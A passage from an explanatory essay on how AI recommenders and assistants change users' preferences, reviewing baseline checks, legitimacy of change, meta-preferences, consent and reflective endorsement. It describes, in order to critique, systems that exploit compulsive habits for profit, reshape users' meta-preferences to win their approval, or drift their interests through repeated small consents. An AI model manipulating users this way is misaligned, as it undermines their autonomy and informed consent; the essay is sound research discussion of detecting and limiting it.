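Designers can keep a baseline check without treating the baseline as a goal. A large departure could trigger a review, in which people consider facts missing from the model. The check would flag the maths tutor and the personal trainer, and reviewers could then approve them. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes their own rule, designers might reconsider whether to build the system at all.

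An alarm makes false positives less serious, but it doesn't detect harm that would have happened anyway. If the gambler's interest rises to 0.80 with a chatbot and would have risen to 0.80 without it, there is no departure to review. Designers would need a separate check for harmful outcomes, whatever their cause. Reviewers also need a standard for deciding which departures are good, and a company that profits from a shift may not be the best judge of it.

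Another option is to choose a baseline that already includes desirable change, such as the human tutor Kanwal and Tran suggest for education. Suppose a pupil's interest in algebra would be 0.35 if she studied alone, 0.60 with a human tutor and 0.65 with an AI tutor. The AI tutor's departure is 0.30 from the studying-alone baseline but only 0.05 from the human-tutor baseline. Using the human tutor as the baseline assumes that a human tutor's influence is acceptable. Oddly, it also means that an AI tutor much better than a human one could exceed a limit on influence simply by teaching well.

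Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how fast preferences change. Slower change gives people more time to notice and object. But the same limit slows recovery from an addiction as much as it slows becoming addicted. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline isn't enough when people are already on a harmful course, such as addiction, discrimination or violence.

### Judging how a change came about

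The legitimacy of a change, in Ammann's sense, depends on how it happened, not on whether the new values are good. This avoids having to judge the result by either set of values. Bob's conversion is bad by his old values and good by his new ones, so the verdict would depend on whether it was judged before or after he converted.

Ammann illustrates the idea with three people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts. Another joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to convert its members. The third had no particular interest in jazz until a recommender kept showing them videos about it. Most people would accept the first change and reject the second, although all three people end up with the same taste.

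As a starting point, Ammann proposes that the difference is how far people direct the process themselves and whether they can still slow, stop or redirect it. The recommender's case is mixed because nobody coerced the viewer, but the viewer didn't set out to learn about jazz, and the platform may have exploited compulsive habits for profit.

Designers could use a baseline check to establish that the recommender caused the viewer's love of jazz, but not to judge whether the viewer is more like the concert-goer or the cult member. For that, they would have to find out whether viewers knew what the recommender was doing and could have stopped it. A user who keeps getting jazz videos after trying to get rid of them has less control than one who can remove them with a click, even if both end up with the same tastes.

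### Asking people which changes they want

Designers can also ask users which changes they would welcome. The answers express meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Somebody who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't has what Ashton and Franklin call a guilty pleasure. Some meta-preferences concern the future. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that gradually introduced him to mushroom recipes would change his taste in a direction he had chosen.

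People also care about how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these attitudes preference-change preferences, and they distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. A person might be happy to learn to like mushrooms by trying recipes but object if a site caused the same change by hiding everything else.

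Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it inferred from a woman's viewing that she loves 1970s musicals, she could say that this doesn't reflect what she wants, and the recommender could treat those viewings as an anomaly.

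Such questions could supply information that the payoffs for Bob and Diana leave out. Diana may dislike being nudged while she is tired and still want to be someone who exercises, whereas Bob doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues' model can't represent this difference directly, because its reward functions evaluate the system's actions but not changes from one state of mind to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding evaluations of those changes in future work.

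A recommender that asks for consent still needs a user simulator. Before it can ask a reader whether she would accept a stronger interest in crime stories, it has to predict that a particular series of articles would produce that interest. If the prediction is wrong, the change she undergoes won't be the one she consented to.

### When the system has shaped the endorsement

The answer may also depend on when somebody asks. In the three examples, simply asking people whether they approve of the system's influence would get these answers.

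| | Asked before the change | Asked after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | No | Yes |
| Diana, while tired | No | Yes |
| Derek | Yes | No |

Kanwal and Tran propose a test called reflective endorsement, in which the person judges the whole course of events from her final state of mind. The test measures regret, or how strongly she would prefer some readily available alternative. Derek's life as a poet fails the test because by then he would rather not be one. Bob's conversion passes with no regret because, as a conspiracy theorist, he considers constant exposure the best possible policy. But he would have been equally satisfied if the system had left him alone, so the test can't distinguish between the two outcomes. Regret is useful evidence that something went wrong, especially if the system had a strong incentive to prevent it. The absence of regret is weak evidence that nothing did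 when the system may have changed the standard the person judges by.

Besides endorsement, Kanwal and Tran set other conditions, including one they call epistemic integrity, which requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not increase on average. If the conspiracy theories are false, this condition rules out Bob's conversion whatever he says afterwards. It is stronger than endorsement here because the evidence about the theories doesn't depend on Bob's state of mind. But it covers only factual errors, so it wouldn't help with a taste for jazz or a change in moral outlook.

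Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could aim to change users' meta-preferences first and then their preferences, with their apparent approval, though they don't know how easy this would be. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, walking past a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But a brief temptation is a weaker test of stability than years of using a recommender, and they acknowledge that major experiences such as chronic illness can change meta-preferences.

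Repeated consent can fail even if every answer is sincere. Suppose a reader's interest in crime stories is 0.50, and she would accept an increase of at most 0.05. Once her interest reaches 0.55, the site asks again, and she now considers 0.60 acceptable. After ten rounds, her interest is 1.00. She approved every step, but at the start she would have accepted only the first tenth of the change.

She could prevent this by setting a permanent limit of 0.55 at the start, but she might later be stuck with a limit she no longer wants. In one version of Carroll and colleagues' story, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Following the first instruction protects her from temptation, or from an assistant that has persuaded her to change her mind, but it also overrides her if she changed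 her mind for good reasons.

A control group could help show how much the system has shaped people's approval. Suppose a site randomly assigns people to its recommender or to a chronological page, then asks both groups whether they would welcome a stronger interest in crime stories. If 70 percent of the recommender's users say yes and 30 percent of the others do, the recommender has raised approval by 40 percentage points. The site should then be wary of treating the first group's approval as independent support for the change. But the 30 percent figure isn't necessarily the right standard. The recommender's users may have been won over, or they may have learned to appreciate something the others haven't yet tried.
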